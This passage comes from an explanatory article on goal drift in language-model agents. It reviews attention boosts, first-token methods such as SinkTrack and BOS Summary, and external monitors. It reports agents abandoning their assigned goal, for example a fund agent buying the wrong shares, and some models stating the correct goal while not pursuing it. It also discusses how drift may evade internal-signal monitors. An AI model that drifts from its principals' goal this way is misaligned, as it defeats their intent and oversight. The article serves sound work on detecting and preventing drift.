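A developer who controls the model can boost its attention to the goal instead. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A boost that grew with the length of the text raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent. But such boosts also caused considerable repetition. In a similar test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, they raised the share of answers that talked about the instruction in their second half from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after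 its story had ended.

The benefit was smaller in eight-turn conversations, where the larger model stayed in French from start to finish in 78 per cent of conversations without a boost and 84 to 91 per cent with one. With only 32 conversations per setting, that difference could be due to chance. The tests also did not include an agent with a transcript full of actions against its goal.

### Storing the goal in the first token

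Another remedy uses the first token of the text, which keeps attracting attention however long the text grows. This token normally carries no information about the prompt, because it can attend only to itself. *SINKTRACK* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses it to store the instruction or image. Replacing the token's value with an average of the prompt produced meaningless output. The final method, SinkTrack, instead lets the first token take in the prompt through cross-attention at every fifth layer, and leaves the computation for the other tokens unchanged. It requires no training and hardly slows the model.

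Liu and colleagues report that on M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 66.9 per cent of questions correctly with SinkTrack and 44.1 per cent with an ordinary instruction to think step by step.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, could not reproduce this advantage. In their test of the same model, step-by-step prompting alone scored 63.0 per cent and SinkTrack scored 62.7. Most of the original gain therefore seems to come from a weak baseline. SinkTrack's average score over four tests was lower than that of step-by-step prompting on three of the four vision-language models.

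Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used SinkTrack's published settings without tuning them for each task. Their method lets the first token attend to the whole prompt at a single layer, and it beat step-by-step prompting by an average of 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The tests used questions about images, so they did not measure whether either method can keep an agent to its goal over a long run. Storing the goal in the first token could also be a disadvantage if the user later changes the goal, because the token would still carry the old one.

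### Checking the agent from outside

Besides trying to prevent drift with the remedies above, a developer can try to detect it. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) combines three internal signals into an index computed while the model writes. Falling attention to the prompt counts for 40 per cent of the index, unusually high or low certainty about the next token for 35 per cent, and change in the model's internal state for 25 per cent. In models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the index predicted repetition and declining performance well.

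It is less clear that the index would detect goal drift, because an agent can buy the wrong shares while writing fluently and with ordinary confidence. Attention to the prompt is also an uncertain sign, because attention weights are weak evidence of influence and fall as the context grows. Marwah and colleagues found almost no attention to the prompt from the start of the answer when the context was 1,446 tokens long.

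Asking the agent about its goal is not enough either. In Arike and colleagues' study, agents that drifted more were more likely to name the wrong goal. But several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested named the right goal and still failed to pursue it.

A more direct check compares the agent's actions with the goal. For the investment fund, a program could calculate after every trade how much money is in each group of companies, much as the researchers did to score drift. Where a simple rule can't check the goal, a second model could judge each proposed action. None of these studies tests such a checker, but their results suggest that it should receive the original goal, the proposed action and the current state of the task, without the agent's full transcript, from which it might inherit the drift.

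The checker also has to look at what the agent fails to do. An agent that never sells its high-emission shares gives the checker no wrong action to block, but its portfolio gets no closer to the goal. If the checker finds drift, passing the whole transcript to a stronger model may pass on the drift. It is safer to start a fresh agent with the original goal and a handover note that someone has checked against that goal.
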